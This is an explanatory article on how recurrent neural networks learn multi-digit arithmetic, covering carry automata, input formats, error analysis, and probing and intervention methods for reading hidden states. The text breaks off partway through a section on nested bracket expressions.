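# How recurrent neural networks do multi-digit arithmetic, and how their algorithms can be recovered

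## Recurrent networks and the arithmetic they are given

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same update at every step. Between steps it keeps a vector called the hidden state, which is its only memory of what came before. Engineers used recurrent networks for speech recognition, handwriting recognition and machine translation until the late 2010s, when the Transformer, which processes a whole sequence at once, replaced them in most of these uses.

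Researchers who want to know what a trained network does internally often give it multi-digit addition or multiplication, because these tasks have familiar procedures, such as long addition, that they can look for inside the network. For translation, nobody can write down the procedure the network ought to have found. Training usually supplies only digits and correct results, so if the network keeps track of a carry, it does so in a form that arose as its weights were adjusted and that need not resemble the written method.

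### The network and its training

The simplest recurrent network, the Elman network, computes its hidden state at step $t$ as

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at that step (for addition, a code for one digit of each number), $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The tanh function maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. An output layer turns the hidden state into $y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t + b_y)$, a list of probabilities with one entry for each possible digit. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, used this network for addition in base 2 and base 4, with 20 hidden units and some noise inside the tanh. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write the scheme more generally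 as $h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)$ and $y_i = g(h_i)$, and use small feed-forward networks for $f$ and $g$.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so if it handles one column of a sum correctly, it already has the weights it needs to handle a column fifty places later. Early digits can affect later output only through the hidden state.

The simple network recomputes its whole hidden state at every step, which makes it hard to hold a value still. Two popular variants add gates: vectors with entries between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiply other vectors entry by entry. The Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM) has a separate memory cell $C_t$ next to the hidden state:

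$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

*A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) explains that the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to discard, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ to write, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell to output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. *A Comparison of Adaptation Techniques and Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2018) gives its update as $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, where the update gate $z_t$ determines how far each entry moves towards its candidate value, and a reset gate determines how much of the old state enters that candidate. An LSTM can keep a number almost unchanged for many steps if its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0. Addition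 sometimes requires this, because a carry can travel through many columns in a row.

A loss function measures how far the output probabilities are from the correct digits. Training uses gradient descent, which moves every weight slightly at each step in the direction that lowers the loss. To compute that direction, one unrolls the recurrent network. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) describes the unrolled network as a deep network with one copy of the model per time step, to which ordinary backpropagation applies. The copies share their weights, so the gradient for one weight is the sum of its gradients at every place it occurs (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

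This method has difficulty learning dependencies that span many steps. The influence of the hidden state at step $k$ on the hidden state at step $t$ is a product of $t-k$ matrices, one per step. If each factor shrinks the signal by 10%, about 7% of it is left after 25 steps (the vanishing gradient problem). If each factor stretches it by 10%, the signal grows almost elevenfold (the exploding gradient problem). Oliva and Lago-Fernández sent gradients back at most 25 steps. For addition, the dependencies at risk are long carry chains such as 99,999 + 1, where the lowest column determines the highest digit.

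### Addition and multiplication by columns

To add 478 and 356, we start with the ones column, where 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, with no carry, so the result is 834. The ones column affects the rest of the calculation only through its carry of 1.

Multiplication needs one more operation before the carrying starts. To compute 47 × 86, one multiplies each digit of the first number by each digit of the second, then adds the partial products that belong to the same position. These totals are the column sums.

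| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Incoming carry | Total | Digit written | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 and 4 × 6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The written digits, read from the bottom, are 4042. School multiplication uses the same partial products but arranges them in rows, one per digit of the multiplier, and performs some carries earlier.

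In general, let $s_k$ be the column sum at position $k$ and $c_k$ the carry that comes in, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

$$d_k = (s_k + c_k) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The remainder is the digit and the quotient is the next carry. Addition follows the same two formulas with $s_k = a_k + b_k$, the sum of the two digits in that column. In multiplication the column sum is $s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$, which combines digits from different places, and more of them as the numbers get longer. The middle column of a product of two three-digit numbers already contains three partial products and can reach 243. A network that multiplies therefore has to retrieve digits from different places to compute a column sum, which a network that adds does not have to do.

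### Carries as the states of an automaton

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. If it also writes a symbol at each step, it is called a transducer, or Mealy machine. *Note on the negative base xor sequence $n\oplus_{-b}(-n)$* (2025) gives the standard definition: a set of states, an initial state, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol, and an output function that gives the symbol written from the same pair.

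Column addition fits this definition when the machine receives one digit of each number per step, lowest digit first, and writes one digit of the result per step, an arrangement called digit-serial input. The states are the carries 0 and 1, and the machine starts in 0. Two states are enough because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, which produces a carry of 1. One state would be too few because the correct output for the digits 0 and 0 is the incoming carry. Of the hundred possible digit pairs, 45 have a sum of at least 10 and set the carry to 1 whatever it was before, and 45 have a sum of at most 8 and set it to 0 whatever it was before. The other ten sum to exactly 9 and leave the carry unchanged, so they are the only pairs that pass information from earlier columns on to later ones.

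Adding more numbers at once requires more states. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent controllers on such tasks. They note that the carry can be 0, 1 or 2 when three numbers are added, and ranges from 0 to 8 when a long number is multiplied by a single digit.

If the multiplier is a fixed number $m$, the machine reads only the digits of the other factor. *Determining Smallest Path Size of Multiplication Transducers Without a Restricted Digit Set* (Mittal and Mittal, 2023) describes this machine. It multiplies the current digit by $m$, adds the carry and divides the total by 10. It writes the remainder, and the quotient becomes the next carry, which is the machine's state. For $m = 7$ and the number 478, the totals are 56, 54 and 33, the carries are 5, 5 and 3, and the result is 3346. The carry starts at 0, and whenever it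 is at most $m-1$, the total is at most $9m + (m-1) = 10m - 1$, so the next carry is also at most $m-1$. The machine therefore never has more than $m$ states. *Finding Permutiples of a Known Base and Multiplier* (Holt, 2024) uses the same bound to study numbers whose multiples are rearrangements of their own digits.

The machine also can't have fewer than $m$ states, because each value from 0 to $m-1$ occurs as a carry for some input, and no two of these carries can share a state. If the remaining digits are all zeros, the machine writes out its carry, so different carries give different output. Multiplication by 10 is a good check on this argument. It only shifts the digits by one place, but a digit-serial machine must write each digit one step after reading it, so it needs ten states to store the digit in between.

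The number of states is the same whether the digits are read from the lowest or the highest. *Minimal automaton for multiplying and translating the Thue-Morse set* (2019) contains an automaton that checks a multiplication by $m$ from the highest digit down, and its states are again the numbers from 0 to $m-1$. With 47 fixed, a machine that computes 47 × 86 by reading 86 from the lowest digit gets the totals 282, 404, 40 and 4, with carries of 28, 40 and 4, and it needs 47 states in all. When both factors are given as input, no fixed number of states is enough for every length.

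Recurrent networks can in principle emulate any finite-state transducer. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) lists simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs among the models with this ability. The output layer receives only $h_t$, so the hidden state must contain the digit about to be written as well as the carry. In base 10 the possible totals run from 0 to 19, which gives twenty combinations of digit and carry; in base 2 there are four. Michaud and colleagues found four tight groups of hidden states in a network trained on binary addition, and interpreted them as encoding the output bit and the carry bit. The next column depends only on the carry, so only two states must stay distinct for later steps, but even a network with no redundant states will show more than two groups.

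### What the input format makes a network remember

The two-state adder depends on digit-serial input. Oliva and Lago-Fernández used this format, with two digits in and one digit out at each step, and a separator symbol at the end of each sum, where the correct output is the last carry. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise fed two binary numbers to their networks in parallel, starting from the least significant bit. Once the network has computed a column, it can discard both digits and needs to keep only the carry, however long the numbers are.

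The other common format presents the whole problem as a string, the way a person would type it, and the network gives the answer afterwards. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) gave their network inputs such as "101+1=" and required the result in reverse order, here "011." The first number ends before the second begins, so the network must store the first number in full. Different first numbers give different sums when the same second number follows, so each must lead to a different hidden state. For decimal numbers of up to six digits, that makes a million distinct states, compared with two in the digit-serial format, and the count grows tenfold with every further digit.

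Joulin and Mikolov gave a recurrent network several external stacks, lists it could push symbols onto and pop them from, and examined one trained copy that generalised to longer numbers. It kept the first number on one stack and the second on another, and used a third to mark the second number's length. To produce the answer, it popped the stored digits while another stack switched between two values to indicate whether there was a carry. Most of the task is storage, and the two-state adder operates only in the last stage.

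An ordinary recurrent network has no stacks, so it must store the number in its hidden state. It could hold the number as a single value, multiplying by ten and adding each new digit as it arrives. *Rational Transductors* (2026) proves that two linear units can do this exactly for numbers of any length, given unlimited precision. It also observes that a network with tanh units cannot, because its activations are bounded while the value grows without limit. A tanh unit could store the number as a fraction instead, but the fractions for neighbouring numbers get closer together as the numbers get longer. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven decimal digits per unit, so adding units raises the limit but does not remove it.

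*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) classes binary addition among the tasks that exceed a finite controller. Every machine tested there needed an external store for the task. Without one, the machines answered at most 53% of the symbols in their own training inputs correctly. LSTMs and Transformers reached at most 64.5% on the task. Since two states are enough for binary addition in the digit-serial format, these figures reflect what a machine has to store when it cannot read both numbers together, rather than a difficulty with carrying itself.

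A few experiments move part of the storage outside the network. Zaremba and colleagues wrote the two numbers in adjacent rows of a grid and let the network move a reading head over it, one cell at a time. The network doesn't have to store the operands, but it must remember the upper digit while it reads the lower one, and it must move the head correctly. Papazov and colleagues used an agent that also writes on the grid, and trained it on the recorded moves of a correct program. Because the grid can hold the partial results, that program can do decimal addition with 20 states and decimal multiplication with 108. So when one network adds correctly and another fails, the first thing to compare is how each one received the digits.

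### What it means to have learned an algorithm

The statement that a network learned column addition can mean three things. The weakest is the behavioural claim that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm. A representational claim adds that the hidden state contains the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as the carry. A causal claim adds that the network's output depends on those quantities in the same way the algorithm's output does. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

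A claim based on a network's behaviour is only as strong as the choice of test inputs. An adder that never stores a carry could instead remember the last six pairs of digits, work out the carry from them, and guess 0 if all six pairs sum to 9. It would add two random 100-digit numbers incorrectly about once in 20,000 sums, so it would probably get a perfect score on an ordinary test set. Trained networks do fail in this way. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) examines a network that repeatedly applies one learned local rule to its whole memory. Trained models answered more than 99% of random long test cases correctly but failed when a carry had to pass through many columns. For decimal addition, most became unreliable after about six columns. Testing only on short inputs can mislead in a similar way. Zaremba and colleagues found LSTMs that reversed short sequences without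 error but had come to depend implicitly on the training length, and failed completely on longer sequences.

To support a claim that a network represents some quantity, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from the network's hidden state. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) took this approach with Transformers. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, the team could decode running sums from the internal states of a model that had learned to multiply, but not from those of a conventionally trained model that had failed.

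If a digit-serial adder is correct on every input, its hidden state must determine the carry, because when the next two digits are both zero, the correct output is the carry. This doesn't establish how the state encodes the carry, which may be spread across several units. Michaud and colleagues point out that when the update is linear, one can transform the hidden state by any invertible matrix, adjust the weights to match, and obtain a network with different internals and identical output. If a probe predicts the carry accurately on random sums, that is poor evidence that the network retains anything from earlier columns. The current pair of digits determines the next carry in 90% of cases, so a probe that detects only those two digits and guesses in the other 10% will be right about 95% of the time.

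Even a quantity that is clearly present in a network's activations may not affect its output. Showing that it does requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports such a test on a six-layer Transformer trained to multiply. The experimenters copied the internal state at one position from a source problem into a target problem and counted how often the output digit became the one that the source's carry implied. At positions that the model does not use, the target keeps its own digit and the score is close to zero. At the last layer, the copy succeeds by construction because the state there alone determines the output, so the experimenters treat that case as a check on the method.

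In a recurrent network, earlier steps can affect later ones only through the hidden state. Replacing the whole state at any step therefore makes every later digit follow the problem the new state came from, whatever algorithm the network uses. It is more informative to change only the part of the state thought to hold the carry. If someone switches the carry into the tens column of 478 + 356 from 1 to 0, column addition predicts 824 instead of 834. The tens digit drops from 3 to 2, but the hundreds digit stays at 8 because 7 + 5 produces a carry even without the incoming 1. If the hundreds digit also changes, either the edit affected something other than the carry or the network isn't adding by columns.

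## What accuracy and errors reveal about the learned procedure

One can study a trained network without examining its internals by choosing inputs, recording the answers, and asking which procedure would produce them. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because very different procedures can reach the same score. In the description-length study by Lan and colleagues, ordinary networks reached at most 79.4% accuracy on binary addition, but one can't tell from that figure alone which sums they got wrong.

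A proposed procedure becomes convincing when it predicts a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2024) gives an example using small Transformers that computed the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers. One model, given numbers in base 10, was correct for only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, all products of 2s and 5s. For almost every other pair, it answered with the largest of those 13 numbers that divides both inputs, so it gave 5 when the GCD was 15 and 1 when the GCD was 7. Charton could therefore predict nearly all of the model's answers from one rule, although the rule doesn't describe how the layers carry it out.

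### Four tests for addition

A network may add numbers column by column, carrying from one column to the next. It may instead have memorised the sums of short blocks of digits, which it joins without carrying between blocks. Or it may estimate the size of the result, as a person does when they say that 478 + 356 is a little over 800. Four tests help distinguish these procedures.

One clue to the learned procedure is accuracy at each digit position. If a network adds column by column and makes occasional slips, its accuracy should be about the same in every column except the ones column, which receives no carry. A network that never carries always gets the ones digit right and gets each of the others right about half the time. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) proves that the average carry out of column $j$ in a sum of two random decimal numbers is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 10^{-j})$,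 which is 0.45 for the ones column, 0.495 for the tens and almost 0.5 in later columns. If a network adds two-digit blocks from a table and doesn't carry between them, accuracy alternates between digits. Above the lowest block, the lower digit of each block is wrong whenever a carry should have entered, about half the time, but the upper digit is wrong only if the block's lower digits also sum to 9, about 5% of the time. A network that estimates the sum gets the leading digits right but gets the last digits right no more often than by guessing.

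The carry-chain test compares sums such as 999 + 1 and 111 + 1. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) defines a chain for binary numbers as one position that generates a carry, followed by positions that pass it on. In decimal, a column passes a carry on when its digits sum to 9, so 999 + 1 has a chain of three columns and 111 + 1 has none. If a network's stored carry fades over time, its accuracy falls as chains get longer, whereas a network that estimates the sum is about equally far off on both examples.

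Length generalisation distinguishes a reusable rule from memorised answers, because a network that had only memorised three-digit sums couldn't add four-digit numbers. It doesn't show that the rule is correct, since a network that ignores carries can do so at any length. Accuracy on whole answers also falls as sums get longer, even if the procedure stays the same. An adder that gets 99.9% of columns right, with independent errors, gets about 99% of ten-digit sums right but only about 90% of hundred-digit sums.

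The last test sorts wrong answers by their distance from the correct one. A carry into the column worth $10^k$ adds $10^k$ to the result, so losing a carry lowers the answer by $10^k$ and adding an extra one raises it by $10^k$. A single carry error can change several digits. If a network loses the carry out of the ones column in 999 + 1 but otherwise adds correctly, it answers 990, which differs from 1000 in three digits but is exactly 10 too low. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) applies a digit-level version of this test to language models, counting a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an extra carry.

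| Test | Columns with a carry, occasional slips | Two-digit blocks, no carry between them | Estimate of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by position | Nearly level | Alternates between about 50% and 95% above the lowest block | High for leading digits, about 10% for the last |
| Longer carry chains | Lower accuracy if the carry fades | Failure once a carry must leave a block | Little effect |
| Longer numbers | Same accuracy per column | Same accuracy per digit | Leading digits still right |
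| Typical error | A power of ten | 100, 10,000 and so on, or a sum of these | Irregular |

A recent study of language models shows how much the choice of test sums matters. These models write the highest digit first, so they have to determine a carry before they write the digits of the columns it comes from. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) built five sets of 100 three-digit sums, each with a different carry pattern. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined the carry, and often got it wrong when the tens digits summed to 9, as in 147 + 255. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models look one column ahead and guess if that column sums to 9. They calculate that this heuristic would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured on random sums. But the calculation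 treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. If digits are drawn uniformly, one column in ten sums to 9, and the predicted accuracy drops to 95%. The results on the five designed sets are therefore better evidence for the heuristic than the match in overall accuracy.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, classified models' errors on sums of up to 100 digits. Most came from misaligning the numbers or from what they call close carries, where the model carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when it totals 10. These two types account for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several models, close-carry errors looked independent, with a fixed chance $p$ of failure at each place one could occur, so a sum with $n$ such places comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$.

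Errors in the close-carry category are still consistent with more than one procedure. A column total includes the incoming carry, so a total of 10 can be 9 plus a carry or 10 without one. A model that cannot propagate a carry through a column whose digits sum to 9 would fail on the first combination. A model that only approximates each column total, and sometimes puts it on the wrong side of 10, would fail on both. For random digits, just over half of close-carry columns have digits that sum to 9, so sorting the errors again by digit sum would help distinguish the two procedures.

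### An LSTM that read sums as text

*Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained LSTMs to predict the output of short Python programs and included plain addition as a task whose difficulty is easier to judge. The network, which had two layers of 400 cells, read inputs such as `print(398345+425098)` one character at a time. It then produced the sum from the highest digit down, so it had to store both numbers and account for carries from digits it had not yet produced.

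"Learning to Execute" (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) compared four schedules for training a network to add. The first used only sums of the full length. The second started with one-digit numbers and moved to longer ones whenever progress stopped. The third chose the length at random for each example, and the fourth combined the second and third. With the fourth schedule, the network reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers.

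That figure appears to be the accuracy per character rather than per sum. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per character would make about 90% of ten-digit answers entirely correct. Zaremba and Sutskever also scored the network with teacher forcing, which means that it received the correct earlier digits as input when predicting each digit, even if its own predictions had been wrong. They warn that accuracy would almost surely be lower without this help. The help is considerable because the correct digit in one column reveals whether a carry came in from the right. The network then has to anticipate a long carry only once, at the highest digit the carry changes.

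The paper prints each network's answers to twenty sums, ten with numbers of up to six digits and ten with up to eight, but doesn't classify the errors. Classifying them by hand gives a different pattern for each schedule.

| Training schedule | Correct sums out of 20 | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full length only | 0 | First three digits right in 18 sums, last digit right in 1 |
| Gradual increase | 2 | Mostly the tens digit in the shorter sums, always the hundreds digit in the longer ones |
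| Mixed lengths | 15 | A single digit, always off by one |
| Combined | 20 | None |

The network trained only on full-length sums gave approximate answers. For 32,847,917 + 95,908,452, it gave 128,899,997 instead of 128,756,369. The gradually trained network always got the last digit right, but in sum after sum it got a digit wrong in nearly the same place, by varying amounts. None of the three procedures predicts this pattern. It looks more like a failure to store or retrieve one digit of the operands, which would fit Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation for the weakness of gradual training. They suggest that a network trained on short numbers spreads them over its whole memory, then has to reorganise that memory to make room for another digit.

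The mixed network's errors concern carries. In five of the twenty sums, a carry has to pass through a column whose digits sum to 9. The network lost the carry in four of these five and made only one error in the other fifteen. When a column summed to 9 but received no carry, the network got the next higher digit right. This is what one would expect if it used only the digits one column ahead to predict each carry, and predicted no carry when they summed to 9, much like the language models that Baeumel and colleagues tested a decade later. Twenty sums are a small sample, but overall accuracy would not have suggested this hypothesis.

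The combined network correctly added even 15,982,788 and 54,043,908, where a carry crosses two columns whose digits add to nine, though it did so with teacher forcing. Zaremba and Sutskever cautioned that carry-free addition or a memorised table of two-digit sums could also score reasonably well. They also noted that their training and test sums came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test length generalisation.

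### Networks trained with other carry rules

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, did test it, and varied the carry rule itself. In ordinary addition one carries 1 when the digits sum to at least the base $b$. An alternative carry function $f$ is a different table of what to carry for each pair of digits. The rest of the procedure stays the same, with every sum taken modulo $b$:

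$$s_j = n_j + m_j + c_j, \qquad c_{j+1} = f(n_j, m_j) + f(n_j + m_j, c_j)$$

Here $n_j$ and $m_j$ are the digits in column $j$, $s_j$ is the digit written and $c_j$ the incoming carry. The formula applies $f$ twice because adding the incoming carry can itself cause a carry. For $f$ to count as valid, the resulting addition must match addition of integers under some other way of writing them, at least for two-digit numbers. There are $b^{b-2}$ such functions, which makes 3 in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5. In base 3 they are as follows (adding 0 never causes a carry):

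| Digits added | Digit written | Usual carry | Carry of 2 | Mixed carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The carry of 2 gives ordinary addition with the symbols 1 and 2 swapped. It is what Dawes and colleagues call a Single Value function, one that carries either 0 or one fixed value. The mixed carry is a Multiple Value function. It is the rule of balanced ternary, where the symbol 2 stands for −1, so 1 + 1 = 3 − 1 is written as 2 with a carry of 1. As *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (2012) explains, digits centred on zero produce fewer carries. In base 3, two of the nine digit pairs cause a carry instead of three.

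Dawes and colleagues describe the structure of each carry function with three measures. To compute the fractal dimension, they make a grid of the carry out of column $k$ for every pair of $k$-digit numbers, count the cells $N$ along the borders between different carries, and track how the count grows as the grid gets finer. The estimate at depth $k$ in base $b$ is $\log N / \log b^k$. For the usual carry in base 3 with two-digit numbers, 8 border cells in a 9 × 9 grid give 0.946, and with more digits the value approaches 1, the dimension of a straight line. The frequency of carrying is the share of non-zero entries in these grids. The associativity fraction is the share of number triples for which $(n+m)+p$ equals $n+(m+p)$. Some functions that work for two-digit numbers are not associative for three-digit numbers. With one of them in base 4, adding 001, 002 and 003 gives 322 or 022, depending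 on which two one adds first.

The Single Value functions have a dimension near 1 and are associative at every length. A small group of Multiple Value functions, which Dawes and colleagues call Low Dimensional, have more intricate borders but were fully associative in every test. The remaining functions are even more intricate, and their additions are often not associative.

Dawes and colleagues used single-layer GRUs with a linear output layer and as many hidden units as the base, so three to five. Each network received the two digits of a column one after the other, starting with the lowest column, and then a marker at which it had to output that column's digit of the result. They trained separate networks on all pairs of three-digit numbers for each carry function in bases 3 to 5, with ten random initialisations each, and repeated the experiments with LSTMs of the same size.

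The GRUs learned all the Single Value functions. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and stayed high up to ten digits. They also learned the Low Dimensional functions much better than the other Multiple Value ones, and the gaps between the three groups widened as the numbers got longer. Across all functions, the best accuracy on six-digit numbers had a rank correlation of −0.872 with fractal dimension, −0.656 with frequency of carrying and 0.887 with associativity. (A rank correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the measure orders the functions exactly as accuracy does, or in exactly the reverse order.)

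The coding of the digits also affected how fast the networks learned. When each digit has a separate, unrelated code, the coding doesn't favour one Single Value function over another. When Dawes and colleagues gave neighbouring digits similar codes in base 5, the networks learned the carries of 1 and 4 faster than those of 2 and 3. When they arranged the codes in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, the networks learned the carries of 2 and 3 faster.

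A network that can add ten-digit numbers after training on three-digit ones cannot be relying on a table of whole sums, which suggests that it reuses one rule in every column. Three digits are the fewest that let a carry pass through one column and change a digit beyond it. *NCPU* (2026) found that adders built from learned cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one local rule, generalised reliably to longer numbers only when their training included such a carry.

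It is less clear why some carry functions are harder. The three measures are correlated, and 125 of the 144 functions belong to base 5. The functions also differ in how many states a column adder needs. A Single Value function needs two, because the carry is always 0 or one fixed value, but a Multiple Value function can need up to $b$. A finite automaton can compute every function in the study, so the failures show what these networks learned from three-digit examples, not what a recurrent network can represent.

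Accuracy on longer numbers also rose from base 3 to base 5, which Dawes and colleagues attribute to the larger number of training examples. The base 5 test sums may also be easier, because fewer of them contain long carries. If the digits are uniform, about 25% of ten-digit sums in base 3 contain a carry that passes through at least two columns and changes a digit beyond them, compared with about 11% in base 5. No three-digit training sum contains such a carry. Accuracy by carry-chain length would show how much this matters, but the study reports accuracy only by number length.

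### What the answers leave open

Long carry chains are rare in random decimal sums. The chance that a chain of at least $k$ columns starts at a given column is $0.45 \times 0.1^{k-1}$, since the first column must generate a carry and the digits in each of the others must sum to 9. A ten-digit sum has $11-k$ columns where such a chain can start.

| Chain of at least | Share of random ten-digit sums |
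|---|---|
| 2 columns | 35% |
| 3 columns | 3.6% |
| 4 columns | 1 in 320 |
| 5 columns | 1 in 3,700 |
| 6 columns | 1 in 44,000 |
| 10 columns | 1 in 2.2 billion |

Using longer numbers makes long carry chains only a little more likely, because the chance of a chain grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits but falls tenfold with each column added to the chain. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tests language models on 700 random sums of 5 to 35 digits. On average, such a set contains about five sums with a chain of four or more columns, and it has only a 40% chance of containing even one chain of five. Long chains are more common in binary addition, where a column passes on a carry half the time and about 21% of random ten-bit sums have a chain of at least four positions. These odds explain why the Neural GPU's failures on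 long carries hardly showed up in random tests.

An adder for small numbers can be tested on every input pair. *NCPU* tested its cellular-automaton adders this way and found that eleven of thirteen 4-bit adders were correct on all 256 pairs, while two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all seven of the first 8-bit adder's errors about nine times out of ten. Longer numbers have too many pairs to test them all, so the practical alternative is to construct sums with chosen carry chains.

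Any finite set of answers fits many rules that differ on other inputs, a problem that Dawes and colleagues connect with the philosopher Saul Kripke's doubts about how anyone can know which rule a person is following. Even correct answers on every input would not identify the procedure. For example, one adder might store the carry, while another might store the digit sum of the most recent column where that sum was not 9, and check at each step whether the stored number is at least 10. The two always give the same answers, because a column whose digits sum to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives, but the first adder's memory takes two values and the second's takes eighteen. Distinguishing them therefore requires evidence from their hidden states.

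## How hidden states are read and tested

After adding the columns 8 + 6 and 5 + 4, an adder that stores the carry has a 1 in memory, while one that stores the last digit sum other than 9 has 14. A trained network's memory is an unlabeled vector of perhaps twenty activations. Researchers use probes to find which quantities the vector determines, then use interventions to test whether later output depends on those quantities.

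### Training a probe

To train a probe for the carry, one fixes the network's weights and runs it on a few thousand sums. After each column one records the hidden state $h_t$ and the correct outgoing carry, which follows from the digits. A common choice of probe is

$$P(\text{carry} = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, which amount to 21 numbers for a network with 20 hidden units. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe predicts a carry when the state lies far enough along it. For a quantity with many values, such as the digit sum, one fits a linear regression and reports $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for.

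A probe has to be scored on sums that were not used to fit it. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which probes an LSTM that steers drones, fits its probes on runs from 250 random seeds and tests them on runs from 250 other seeds.

A probe's score should be compared with that of the same probe trained on the current digits alone, since those digits predict the carry about 95% of the time. Columns whose digits sum to 9 make a stricter test, because there the digits don't help and guessing is right about half the time. But even in these columns, the state must also contain the digit to be written, which is 0 if a carry came in and 9 if none did. The probe may therefore be reading that digit rather than a separate record of the carry.

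A powerful probe can also learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy on the real task.

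Control accuracy also depends on the representations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the probes received representations from a randomly initialised model. Control tasks have a further problem for addition. An equivalent control task would assign a random bit to each of the hundred digit pairs. A linear probe given codes for the two digits could fit only part of that table, but it could add the digits and compare the sum with 10, because that rule is linear. The probe would therefore look selective even if the network had only copied its input, so a control task can't replace the comparison with the digits.

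A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that failure shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the place examined. The encoding may also change over time. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed an LSTM language model for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, which the model needs to choose the right verb form. They trained a separate probe at each word and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the words between subject and verb worked on one another's states, but a probe trained at the subject worked poorly at later words. The equivalent check for an adder is to train a probe on the carry out of the tens column and test it at the thousands column.

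### Two ways to evaluate nested brackets

Probes are most informative when two candidate procedures predict different quantities. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2018) used probes to compare procedures in this way. Its GRU read an arithmetic expression with nested brackets one symbol at a time and had to output its value at the end. Each number was a single symbol, so the network did not have to align digit columns or store carries, as it would in multi-digit arithmetic.

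One candidate strategy finishes the inner brackets first, setting aside the unfinished outer parts. The other keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. For (9 − (4 − (2 + 1))), they give these values:

| Last number read | Inner brackets first | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4, with 9 set aside | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| 2 | 2, with 9 and 4 set aside | 5 + 2 = 7 |
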